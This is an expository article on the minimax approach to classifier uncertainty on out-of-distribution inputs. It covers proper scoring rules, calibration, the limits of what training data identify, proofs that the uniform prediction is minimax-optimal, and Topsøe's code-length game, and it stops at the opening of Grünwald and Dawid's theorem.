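# The minimax formulation of uncertainty estimation for classifier inputs outside the training distribution

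## Classifier probabilities and inputs unlike the training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images or sentences, into a fixed list of labels. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which give a probability for every label on the list. They learn to do this from labelled examples, which cover only some of the inputs that people will later feed them. The minimax formulation of uncertainty estimation concerns which probabilities a classifier should give when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues at Google Research put the problem in this form in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020).

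### From an input to a probability

Write $x$ for the input and $K$ for the number of labels. The earlier layers of the network turn $x$, which might be thousands of pixel values, into another list of numbers $h(x)$, the hidden features. The output layer holds a list of weights $\beta_k$ for each label $k$. It multiplies the features by those weights, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is the label's logit, $z_k = h(x)^\top \beta_k$. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

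$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

These $K$ probabilities make up the predictive distribution for $x$. For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities add up to one for any input, so a plain softmax classifier cannot reject all $K$ classes and can at most spread its probability evenly among them.

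Training adjusts the weights in every layer to minimize the average of $-\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the training examples, where $y_i$ is the correct label of example $x_i$. Machine learning researchers usually call this loss cross-entropy. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation, which seeks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The average includes only training examples, so on any other input the network outputs whatever the resulting weights produce.

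### Inside and outside the training distribution

The in-distribution region is the part of the input space from which the training data come. An input outside it is out-of-distribution (OOD).

Liu and colleagues use the example of a chatbot for a weather service. Its labels are the kinds of weather request it can handle, and each one triggers a function of the service. The in-distribution region is the set of sentences about the weather. Users can type anything, however, and a request to book a restaurant table is an OOD input. None of the labels fits it, so the classifier should abstain, but the softmax will still divide a total probability of one among the weather labels.

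A longer version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023), adds an example with images. The example is a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. If it is given a photograph from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two collections of pictures of everyday objects, it has to choose one of the ten digits even if the photograph shows a frog. A badly written 7 may be hard to read, but it is still the kind of input the training data contain. The distinction isn't perfectly clean because, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues concede, some photographs contain numbers.

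The setup assumes that every input, including the frog, has true probabilities $p^*(y \mid x)$ over the same $K$ labels. This is slightly odd, because it is hard to say what those probabilities would be for a frog when the labels are ten digits. Even according to the 2020 paper, off-topic sentences usually do not correspond meaningfully to the chatbot's labels. Without the assumption, though, there would be no true label to score a forecast against.

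### Scoring one forecast

A scoring rule takes a probability forecast and the label that turned out to be true, and returns a number. Here lower is better. Two rules matter for what follows. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the true label, so it is the same quantity that training averages. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, writes the true label as a vector with a one in its own place and zeros elsewhere, and takes the squared distance between that vector and the forecast:

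$$s_{\log}(p, y) = -\ln p_y, \qquad s_{\text{Brier}}(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - \mathbf{1}\{k = y\})^2.$$

Take a digit classifier that gives 0.91 to one label and 0.01 to each of the other nine. (The softmax produces this forecast when one logit stands about 4.5 above nine equal ones.)

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured label is true | $-\ln 0.91 = 0.094$ | $0.09^2 + 9 \times 0.01^2 = 0.009$ |
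| Another label is true | $-\ln 0.01 = 4.605$ | $0.91^2 + 0.99^2 + 8 \times 0.01^2 = 1.809$ |

Both rules penalize confident mistakes heavily, but the Brier score never exceeds 2, while the log score has no upper limit. If the probability of the true label drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the log score doubles to 9.21, but the Brier score can hardly rise any further. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that many people now halve the Brier score, so published figures may run from 0 to 1.

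### Strict propriety

If the true label probabilities are $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is $\sum_k q_k\, s(p,k)$. A scoring rule is proper if forecasting $p = q$ gives the lowest possible expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a higher one.

Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses the linear score, which is the probability the forecast assigned to the true label. The corresponding loss is one minus that probability. Suppose two labels have true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Forecasting these probabilities gives an expected loss of $1 - (0.7^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.42$. Assigning probability 1 to the more likely label lowers the expected loss to 0.30, so the rule rewards overconfidence. A rule that checks only whether the top label was right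 is proper but not strictly proper. It gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same label the same score, so a forecaster has no reason to prefer the true probability.

The log and Brier scores are both strictly proper, and for the Brier score the proof takes a line. Label $k$ is true with probability $q_k$, so its expected contribution to the score is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

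The last term does not depend on the forecast. The rest, summed over the labels, is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, which is zero only when the two are equal. This squared distance is the forecast's excess loss, or its expected score minus the expected score of the true probabilities. Under the log score, the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$, which is also zero only when $p = q$.

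In the ten-digit example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.91 for one digit and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected log score of 0.500 and an expected Brier score of 0.171. These scores are the lowest that any forecast can achieve, and they are above zero because the label is uncertain. Reporting 0.991 and 0.001 instead gives the same top label but worse expected scores of 0.630 and 0.178.

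Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only the true distribution gets the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Why calibration error cannot be the loss

Engineers more often judge a classifier's probabilities by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it gives 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent of its answers are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two figures:

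$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\, P(\hat{y} \text{ is correct} \mid \hat{p}) - \hat{p} \,\big|,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's top label and $\hat{p}$ its probability. This version looks at the top label only. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) distinguishes it from full calibration, which requires the frequencies of all the labels to match the whole predictive distribution.

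In practice, people estimate ECE by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the measure widely used but sensitive to bin size. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that errors in opposite directions can also cancel inside a bin. Better estimation would help with both problems, but not with the more basic problem that a useless forecaster can have an ECE of exactly zero.

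Suppose each digit makes up a tenth of the images. A forecaster who ignores the image and gives every digit a probability of 0.1 will be right a tenth of the time, whichever digit they pick as the answer. Their confidence and accuracy are both 0.1, so their ECE is zero. They also meet the stricter definition, because all ten labels occur as often as the forecast implies. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) observes that reporting the overall label frequencies is always perfectly calibrated, even when some labels are more common than others. A classifier that identifies every digit correctly and with certainty also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0, while the score of the forecaster who ignores the image is 0.90.

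Meteorologists have long used the term climatology for a forecast that is always the historical average. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated a climatological forecaster in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. On each of 10,000 occasions, the simulation drew a number $\mu$ and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew $\mu$ and reported exactly that distribution. The climatological forecaster ignored $\mu$ and reported a wider normal distribution every time, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both passed the standard calibration check, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. So did two other forecasters whose forecasts contained deliberate biases. The check does not measure sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Proper scoring rules take account of both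 sharpness and calibration.

Training a classifier to reduce ECE can move its predictions away from the truth. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) describes a world with two equally common inputs, $a$ and $b$, where the label of $a$ is always 0 and the label of $b$ is always 1. A predictor that gives label 1 a probability of one half on both inputs has an ECE of zero. If its predictions move slightly towards the truth, to 0.49 on $a$ and 0.51 on $b$, the ECE for label 1 jumps to 0.49, because the two inputs no longer share a prediction and their errors no longer average out. The Brier score improves, falling from 0.50 to 0.48. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), with finite samples, a miscalibrated predictor could also have a lower expected error under the calibration measures known until then than one that reported the true probabilities.

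A strictly proper score still takes calibration into account. The average Brier score is the sum of two nonnegative parts. The first measures how far the forecasts are from the label frequencies that go with them, and the second measures how uncertain the label remains once the forecast is known. For the forecaster who ignores the image, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.90. Liu and colleagues rely on this split when they write that the log and Brier scores are upper bounds on the calibration error. Their claim needs a small correction for the Brier score, which bounds the square of the ECE rather than the ECE itself, because its calibration part uses squared gaps. For example, a classifier that always puts 0.91 on the correct digit and 0.01 on each of the others has an ECE of 0.09, which is above its Brier score of 0.009, but its squared ECE is 0.0081, which is below it.

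### Expected risk

Scores so far belong to a single input. The expected risk of a classifier is its average score over inputs and labels drawn from one given distribution:

$$S(p, p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p^*(k \mid x)\, s\big(p(\cdot \mid x), k\big)\Big].$$

A classifier's risk is defined for one given distribution, and the same classifier can have a low risk under one distribution and a very high risk under another. Suppose the digit classifier gives 0.91 to some label on every image. If that label is right 91 per cent of the time, the expected risk is 0.171 under the Brier score and 0.50 under the log score. If the images change and the label is right only half the time, the risks rise to 0.909 and 2.35, although the classifier still gives 0.91 to its chosen label.

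Strict propriety carries over from single forecasts to the average over inputs. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under a strictly proper score, the expected risk is lowest only when the forecast equals the true label probabilities at every input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. A classifier can predict anything on such a set without changing its risk.

Liu and colleagues want the expected risk to be low over the whole input space, including inputs outside the training distribution. Because the true label probabilities for those inputs are unknown, they pose a minimax problem, which is to find the predictive distribution that minimizes the expected risk under the worst-case label probabilities.

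## Why training data cannot settle the risk over all inputs

Every input lies either inside the in-distribution region or outside it, so the expected risk is a weighted average of two risks. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that reach a classifier are OOD, then

$$S(p, p^*) = (1-\varepsilon)\, S_{\text{IND}}(p, p^*) + \varepsilon\, S_{\text{OOD}}(p, p^*),$$

where $S_{\text{IND}}$ is the average score on in-distribution inputs and $S_{\text{OOD}}$ the average score on the rest. Liu and colleagues build their proof on this split. Engineers can estimate the first risk by setting aside some labelled examples and scoring the classifier on them. These held-out examples come from the same region as the training data, so they say nothing about the second risk. They don't reveal $\varepsilon$ either, because it depends on what people send to the classifier once it is in use.

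Training affects the second risk because a network uses the same weights for every input, but it may just as well raise that risk as lower it.

### Two versions of nature

Suppose a post office trains a digit classifier on envelopes from a country where people write 1 as a single vertical line. It then uses the classifier on mail from abroad, where 5 per cent of the digits are written as a vertical line with a long upstroke, a mark that never occurs in the training images. The classifier gives the label 7 a probability of 0.999 on every such mark and each of the other nine labels 1/9000. Ordinary networks are often this confident about unfamiliar inputs. On familiar digits, the classifier's average log score is 0.15.

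The foreign writers might mean 7 by this mark, or they might mean 1. These two possibilities give the same true label probabilities for all familiar digits but different ones for all the unfamiliar marks.

| What the mark means | Log score on the mark | Total expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | $-\ln 0.999 = 0.001$ | $0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.143$ |
| Always 1 | $\ln 9000 = 9.105$ | $0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 9.105 = 0.598$ |

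If the mark means 1, a twentieth of the inputs cause about three quarters of the total risk.

Greater confidence would widen the gap. If the classifier gave 7 a probability of 0.999999, its total risk would fall by at most 0.00005 in the first case but rise to 0.943 in the second. The log score has no upper bound, so neither does the total risk, however rare the OOD inputs are. Under the Brier score, which never exceeds 2, OOD inputs that make up 5 per cent of all inputs can add at most 0.10 to the total risk.

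The training data cannot show which version of nature is the true one. If the examples are independent, the probability of drawing a particular training set is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\, p^*(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Every $x_i$ is a familiar digit, and the two versions agree on familiar digits, so the product is the same for both. A Bayesian who initially thought the mark was twice as likely to mean 7 as 1 would still think so after a billion training examples. Anything else engineers compute from the data, including validation scores and comparisons between architectures, is also the same for both versions. Liu and colleagues note that even infinite in-distribution data would not let a learner minimize the risk over the whole input space.

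More generally, a distribution over inputs and labels does not determine the label probabilities on a set of inputs that has probability zero, and the whole OOD region is such a set under the training distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this undermines several published error bounds for learning across domains. These bounds include the average difference, over the new inputs, between the training domain's labelling rule and the new domain's rule. Where the new inputs fall outside the training region, the training domain's rule can have any values, so the difference is arbitrary and nobody can estimate it. The paper replaces this difference with a comparison between the labels of matched pairs of inputs, one from each domain. This comparison is well defined, but estimating it requires labelled examples from the new domain,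 which the post office does not have.

### A lower bound for every learner

A more cautious classifier than the post office's would do better in the bad case, but no learning method can do well in both cases. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, prove a bound of this kind for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

They take two labellers who disagree only on a set of inputs $S$ that has probability $\eta$. The first labels every input 0. The second labels the inputs in $S$ as 1 and all others as 0. Let a classifier answer 1 on input $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, which covers classifiers that answer at random as well as those that always give the same answer. On an input in $S$, its chance of error is $\pi(x)$ if the first labeller is right and $1 - \pi(x)$ if the second is. These two chances add up to one whatever the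 classifier does. Inputs outside $S$ can only add to the errors, so

$$L_1 + L_2 \ge \eta, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \max(L_1, L_2) \ge \frac{\eta}{2}.$$

The second step uses only the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least their average. The inequality holds for every training set, so it also holds on average over training sets, and it does not involve the sample size.

In the setting of Venkatesh and colleagues, the training data include inputs from $S$ labelled by the first labeller, but the second labeller's rule may apply later. The OOD problem is harder in one respect, because if $S$ is the OOD region, the training data contain no labels for it. Both labellers would produce the same training set, so the learner has no reason to favour either. If 5 per cent of inputs are OOD, any classifier must misclassify at least 2.5 per cent of all inputs under one of the two labellers.

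The same averaging works for the log score. Let the classifier give probabilities $p_7$ and $p_1$ to the two possible meanings of the unfamiliar mark. Its average score on the mark across the two versions of nature is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\ln p_7 - \ln p_1\right) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(p_7\, p_1) \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.693,$$

because two probabilities that add up to at most one have a product of at most a quarter. If the in-distribution risk is 0.15, the total risk under the worse version is therefore at least $0.1425 + 0.05 \times 0.693 = 0.177$. A classifier that gives each meaning a probability of one half has a total risk of exactly 0.177 in both cases. For the Brier score, the corresponding minimum on the mark is 0.5, which adds 0.025 to the total.

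This bound applies to the worse of two outcomes, and the actual outcome may be the better one. If the foreign writers do mean 7, the overconfident classifier has a risk of 0.143, which is lower than the risk of the one that hedged. The post office could not have predicted this from the training data. The bound also covers only two versions of nature, so it is lower than the bound for a mark that could stand for any of the ten digits.

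### How this differs from sampling error

More in-distribution data makes the estimate of the in-distribution risk more precise, but it does not reduce the gap of 0.455 between the two possible total risks. Suppose the log score on familiar digits has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images. The estimate then has a standard error of 0.005 with 10,000 held-out images and 0.0005 with a million.

In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992), the economist Charles Manski separates statistical inference, which concerns what a researcher can conclude from a finite sample, from identification, which concerns what they could conclude from an unlimited one. The label probabilities inside the training region are identified under very weak conditions. To estimate them at a point $x_0$, a researcher can average the labels of all examples within some distance of $x_0$, and reduce that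 distance slowly as the sample grows. If the nearest possible training input is a distance $d_0$ away, this method fails once the allowed distance falls below $d_0$, because there are no examples left to average. Manski traces this failure to the fact that changing the label probabilities at $x_0$ would not change the distribution of the data.

Manski writes that a model's failure cannot be detected outside the training region, although a statistical test can reveal a poor fit inside it. When models fit the data equally well but make different predictions elsewhere, researchers can argue about which model is more plausible or collect new data where the predictions differ.

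Venkatesh and colleagues derive a bound on risk with separate terms for the two kinds of error. One term shrinks to zero as the training set grows. The other is the largest rate of disagreement between any two labellers, which more data from the same process will not reduce. This second term can still be measured by having several annotators label the same inputs. With ten annotators, about 375 inputs are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. It cannot be measured this way for out-of-distribution inputs that have no labels.

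Tests on real data agree with the theory. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares methods that predict a number and an interval that should contain the true value. Tuning the methods on the original data improved their results on shifted data as long as the original data still covered the new region. The gains disappeared under harder shifts, where the original data did not cover the new region. Each method's predictions then depended on its built-in tendencies. Gaussian processes usually captured the true value because their intervals became very wide, while tree-based methods kept repeating their last predictions and missed it. The most suitable tendency varied by dataset, and no family of methods was safe on all of them.

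### Covariate shift is an easier problem

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs in use have a different distribution from the training inputs, but the label probabilities at each input stay the same. If the training data cover all the new inputs, a learner can correct for the shift by weighting each training example by how common its input is in use divided by how common it is in training.

Suppose 90 per cent of the training digits are tidy and 10 per cent untidy, and the classifier's average log score is 0.10 on the tidy ones and 0.60 on the untidy ones. Its training risk is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.15$. If half the digits in use are untidy, the tidy examples get a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and the untidy ones a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The weighted average is 0.35, the correct risk for the new mix. This calculation requires no new labels, but it does require knowing the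 new mix, and the estimate will be noisy if untidy digits are rare in training. If the training data contained no untidy digits, their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, and there would be no untidy scores to weight.

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) makes this distinction in its error bound, which has a separate term for new inputs outside the region that the training data cover. The term is zero when the training inputs and the new inputs cover the same region. Assuming that both sets of inputs share a labelling rule does not help outside the training region, because the training data do not determine the rule there. Both versions of nature in the post office example satisfy this assumption.

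A shared labelling rule may not be enough for a learner to do well in a new domain, even with further conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews impossibility theorems for learners that have labelled examples from one domain and only unlabelled ones from another. In one, both domains share a labelling rule and their inputs are similar by a standard measure of divergence, yet the learner's error can exceed one half with high probability. Another theorem shows that a shared rule is also insufficient when the similarity condition is replaced by the condition that some classifier in the learner's class does well in both domains.

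In the reverse problem, the labelling rule changes while the inputs stay the same. The engineering benchmark includes two datasets of this kind. Their inputs overlap, so a weighting method could produce intervals for some of the new points, 63 per cent in one dataset and 32 per cent in the other. But no check of the inputs alone can detect that the rule has changed.

### Assumptions that would make the problem solvable

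*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task. It is hard to find assumptions weak enough to hold, at least roughly, in real problems but strong enough to improve predictions. Three kinds of assumptions are common.

The first is overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in use can also occur in training. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), an earlier version of Chen and Xia's work, lists its names as absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. Assuming overlap rules out OOD inputs, so it does not help a classifier that must handle them.

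Smoothness would let a learner extend what it knows some distance beyond the training region, but only with a numerical bound on how quickly the function being learned can change. Manski points out that continuity alone gives no information about inputs outside the region, because it does not determine whether a given distance is large or small.

A learner may also know that the true labelling rule belongs to a particular class of models. If the average of $y$ is a linear function of $x$, for example, data from a short stretch of the line determine the rest. Such knowledge helps less in classification. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that even for linear classifiers, no guarantee is possible unless the features that determine the label cover the same range in training and in use.

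A small class of rules is not enough either, because training data can only separate rules that differ on inputs the data can include. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, consider an infinite set of inputs, two labels and a class of three possible rules. At each input, at least two of the three rules must give the same label, so some pair of rules must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the training data come only from those inputs, no amount of data will separate the pair. If a learner then picks one of the two and the other is true, it will be wrong wherever they differ. If every input has some chance of appearing in the training data, however, a large enough sample will identify the right rule in any finite class with high probability.

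Liu and colleagues make none of these assumptions. They require the true label probabilities to match the training distribution inside the in-distribution region, but allow any probabilities outside it.

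## The minimax objective and the uniform prediction

Because the label probabilities outside the training region could be anything, Liu and colleagues do not try to minimize the expected risk under the true distribution. They minimize the worst-case risk instead:

$$\inf_{p}\ \sup_{p^* \in \mathcal{P}^*} S(p, p^*).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a given classifier $p$, the supremum is the highest expected risk that any distribution in the set $\mathcal{P}^*$ can produce. The infimum then selects the classifier for which this highest risk is lowest. (A supremum is a maximum that may only be approached and never reached, and an infimum is the same for a minimum.)

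The minimax objective describes a game between two players. The forecaster first chooses a probability forecast for every possible input. Nature, an imagined opponent, then picks the true label probabilities that maximize the forecaster's risk.

### What nature may choose

The 2020 paper describes $\mathcal{P}^*$, the ambiguity set, only as all possible distributions. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues define it as the set of all distributions whose in-distribution part generates the observed data, with no constraint on the out-of-distribution part.

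In the post office example, the set contains both earlier versions of nature, one in which the unfamiliar mark always means 7 and one in which it always means 1. It also contains every other possibility, such as a distribution in which the mark means 4 half the time and 9 the other half.

The in-distribution part is a single function, but a finite training set determines it only approximately. The proof avoids this difficulty by taking the classifier's learned predictions for in-distribution inputs as given. It also fixes how often each input occurs, so nature chooses the labels of OOD inputs but not their share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.

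### One input at a time

Nature cannot affect the in-distribution risk, so the worst-case risk of a classifier is

$$\sup_{p^*} S(p,p^*) = (1-\varepsilon)\, S_{\text{IND}} + \varepsilon\; \mathbb{E}_{x \text{ OOD}}\Big[\sup_{q}\ \sum_{k=1}^K q_k\, s\big(p(\cdot \mid x), k\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ stands for the label probabilities that nature picks at the input $x$. The supremum can move inside the average because nature's choice at one input does not restrict its choice at any other. To maximize the average, nature just maximizes the expected score at each input separately.

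A forecaster that minimizes the worst-case score at every OOD input also minimizes the average of those scores. To do this, it must be free to choose a different forecast for each input. Liu and colleagues allow this because they optimize over functions rather than network weights. A real network usually cannot change its forecast for one input without changing its forecasts for others.

The separation also fails if nature's choices are linked. Suppose there are ten equally common unfamiliar marks, each of which means either 1 or 7, and the forecaster knows that at most one of them means 1. If they treat each mark separately, they give both labels a probability of one half and get an average log score of 0.693. If they instead give the label 1 a probability of 0.1 on every mark, their average score is at most $0.1 \times 2.303 + 0.9 \times 0.105 = 0.325$.

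Without such links, the problem reduces to a single input with an unknown label. It simplifies further because the expected score $\sum_k q_k\, s(p,k)$ is a weighted average of the $K$ scores $s(p,1), \dots, s(p,K)$, and a weighted average cannot be higher than the largest number in it. Nature does best by putting all its probability on the label with the worst score, so

$$\sup_q \sum_{k=1}^K q_k\, s(p,k) = \max_k\, s(p,k).$$

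The forecaster tries to make the largest of $K$ numbers as small as possible. The solution is the uniform prediction, which gives every label a probability of $1/K$.

### Proof for the log score

The $K$ probabilities in a forecast add up to one, so they cannot all be greater than $1/K$. Some label therefore has a probability of at most $1/K$, and if that label is the true one, the log score is at least

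$$-\ln \frac{1}{K} = \ln K.$$

The uniform prediction scores exactly $\ln K$ whichever label is true. In any other forecast, some label has a probability below $1/K$, so the worst-case score is above $\ln K$. The uniform prediction is therefore the only forecast that minimizes the worst-case score.

### Proof for the Brier score

Multiplying out the squares in the Brier score gives

$$s(p,k) = 1 - 2p_k + \sum_{j=1}^K p_j^2.$$

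The largest of the $K$ scores is at least as large as their average. Since the $p_k$ add up to one, the average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K s(p,k) = 1 - \frac{2}{K} + \sum_{j=1}^K p_j^2.$$

The sum of squares is $\sum_j p_j^2 = \frac{1}{K} + \sum_j \left(p_j - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$, so it is at least $1/K$, with equality only if every $p_j$ is $1/K$. The worst-case score is therefore at least $1 - 1/K$. The uniform prediction gets this score on every label, and any other prediction has a higher average score over the labels and so a higher worst-case score.

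### Ten classes

For ten classes, the uniform prediction has a log score of 2.303 and a Brier score of 0.9. The table compares it with forecasts that favour one label and split the remaining probability equally among the other nine.

| Favoured label | Each other label | Log score if favoured label is true | Worst log score | Brier score if favoured label is true | Worst Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
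| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.19 | 0.09 | 1.661 | 2.408 | 0.729 | 0.929 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.598 | 2.996 | 0.225 | 1.225 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.094 | 4.605 | 0.009 | 1.809 |

The worst-case scores of the 0.91 forecast are about twice those of the uniform prediction. But the uniform prediction can never score well, so whether it is a sensible choice depends on how much weight one gives the worst case.

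In the post office example, the uniform prediction on the unfamiliar mark gives a total risk of $0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.05 \times 2.303 = 0.258$, whatever the mark means. The overconfident classifier's total risk is 0.143 if the mark means 7 and 0.598 if it means anything else. A forecaster who divided the probability equally between 7 and 1 would have a total risk of 0.177 if the mark meant either digit, but an infinite risk if it meant 4.

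The result does not determine the forecasts on a set of inputs with probability zero, because those forecasts do not affect the risk. Liu and colleagues' claim that the minimax solution is unique therefore holds only up to such sets.

Fixing the share of OOD inputs, $\varepsilon$, also matters. If nature could choose this share as well, it could set $\varepsilon$ to one and send only unfamiliar marks. A classifier that gave the uniform prediction on every input would then achieve the lowest possible worst-case risk, 2.303, even though it could not read any familiar digits. With $\varepsilon$ fixed below one, accuracy on familiar digits still lowers the worst-case risk.

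### A proof for every symmetric score

The averaging argument works for any strictly proper score that treats all labels alike. Let $u$ be the uniform prediction. If the score is symmetric between labels, $u$ gets the same score $c$ whichever label is true. For any other forecast $p$,

$$\max_k\, s(p,k)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K s(p,k)\ >\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K s(u,k)\ =\ c.$$

The first step holds because a maximum is at least as large as an average. The second follows from strict propriety. If the true probabilities were uniform, forecasting them would give a strictly better expected score than any other forecast.

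Liu and colleagues remark that their lemma holds only for strictly proper scores, because other scores can have infinitely many optimal forecasts. For example, if the loss is 1 when the forecaster's top label is wrong and 0 otherwise, every forecast has a worst-case loss of 1, so all are equally good. But strict propriety is not necessary for a unique optimum. The linear loss $1 - p_k$ is not proper, yet its worst case is one minus the smallest probability in the forecast, and only the uniform prediction minimizes this. Strict propriety matters more inside the training region, where it makes the true label probabilities the best forecast.

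### Topsøe's code-length game

Liu and colleagues take a more general route to the uniform prediction. They use a theorem that connects minimax problems with entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. The entropy of a distribution $q$ over $K$ labels is

$$H(q) = -\sum_{k=1}^K q_k \ln q_k.$$

Entropy is zero if one label is certain and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if all $K$ labels are equally likely. Under the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes promoted from the 1950s, a forecaster who knows only that the true distribution lies in some set should choose the member of that set with the highest entropy.

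In *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, Topsøe (1979) derived this principle from a game. An observer wants to transmit the results of repeated observations as briefly as possible, and chooses a code that gives each outcome $k$ a codeword of length $\kappa_k$. In Topsøe's idealized version, the lengths can be any nonnegative numbers that satisfy $\sum_k e^{-\kappa_k} = 1$, so making one codeword shorter means making others longer. Nature then picks the distribution of outcomes from a set $C$, and the observer's loss is the average codeword length.

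Choosing a code is the same as choosing a forecast. If $p_k = e^{-\kappa_k}$, the $p_k$ add up to one, and each length $\kappa_k = -\ln p_k$ is a log score. The observer's average cost when the true distribution is $q$ is therefore the expected log score,

$$\sum_{k=1}^K q_k \kappa_k = H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the excess loss of the log score.

Topsøe proved that if $C$ is convex and the entropies in it have a finite upper limit $H_{\max}$, the lowest worst-case cost is exactly $H_{\max}$. (A set of distributions is convex if every mixture of two members is also a member.) The observer has a single optimal code, which corresponds to a distribution $q_C$. Distributions in $C$ whose entropies approach $H_{\max}$ converge to $q_C$. The main step in the proof is the inequality

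$$H(q) + D(q \,\|\, q_C) \le H_{\max} \quad \text{for every } q \text{ in } C,$$

which means that a forecaster who chooses $q_C$ never pays more than $H_{\max}$ on average. The worst-case cost of any other forecast $p$ is at least $H_{\max} + D(q_C \,\|\, p)$.

At an OOD input, $C$ contains every distribution over the labels, so $H_{\max} = \ln K$ and $q_C$ is uniform. For the 0.91 forecast with ten labels, the divergence from the uniform distribution is

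$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.91} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.01} = 1.851.$$

The bound is then $2.303 + 1.851 = 4.154$, which is the forecast's average score over the ten labels. The forecast's worst-case score is 4.605.

The set $C$ does not have to include its boundary. Suppose there are two labels, and the forecaster knows only that the probability of the first is below 0.3. As that probability approaches 0.3, the entropy rises toward 0.611 without reaching it. Nature therefore has no best choice, but the forecaster's best choice is to give the first label a probability of exactly 0.3.

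The convexity assumption is harder to drop. Topsøe gives the example of the set of distributions that each put all their probability on one outcome. Each has zero entropy, but mixing them produces every other distribution. This case is relevant to OOD inputs because one could reasonably think that every input has one definite label. If nature could choose only definite labels, the maximum entropy principle would be useless, because all of nature's choices would have zero entropy. The uniform prediction would still be the minimax forecast, with a worst case of $\ln K$, because nature can always respond optimally to a forecast with a definite label.

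Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) later called the equilibrium of this game a more basic principle than maximum entropy.

### Grünwald and Dawid's theorem

Topsøe's result covers only the log score. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, extended the connection to other losses. They consider a decision maker who picks an action $a$ and suffers a loss $L(x,a)$ when the outcome is $x$. If the outcome has distribution $P$, the expected loss is $L(P,a)$, and the generalized entropy of $P$ is the lowest expected loss that someone who knew $P$ could achieve:

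$$H(P) = \inf_a\, L(P,a).$$

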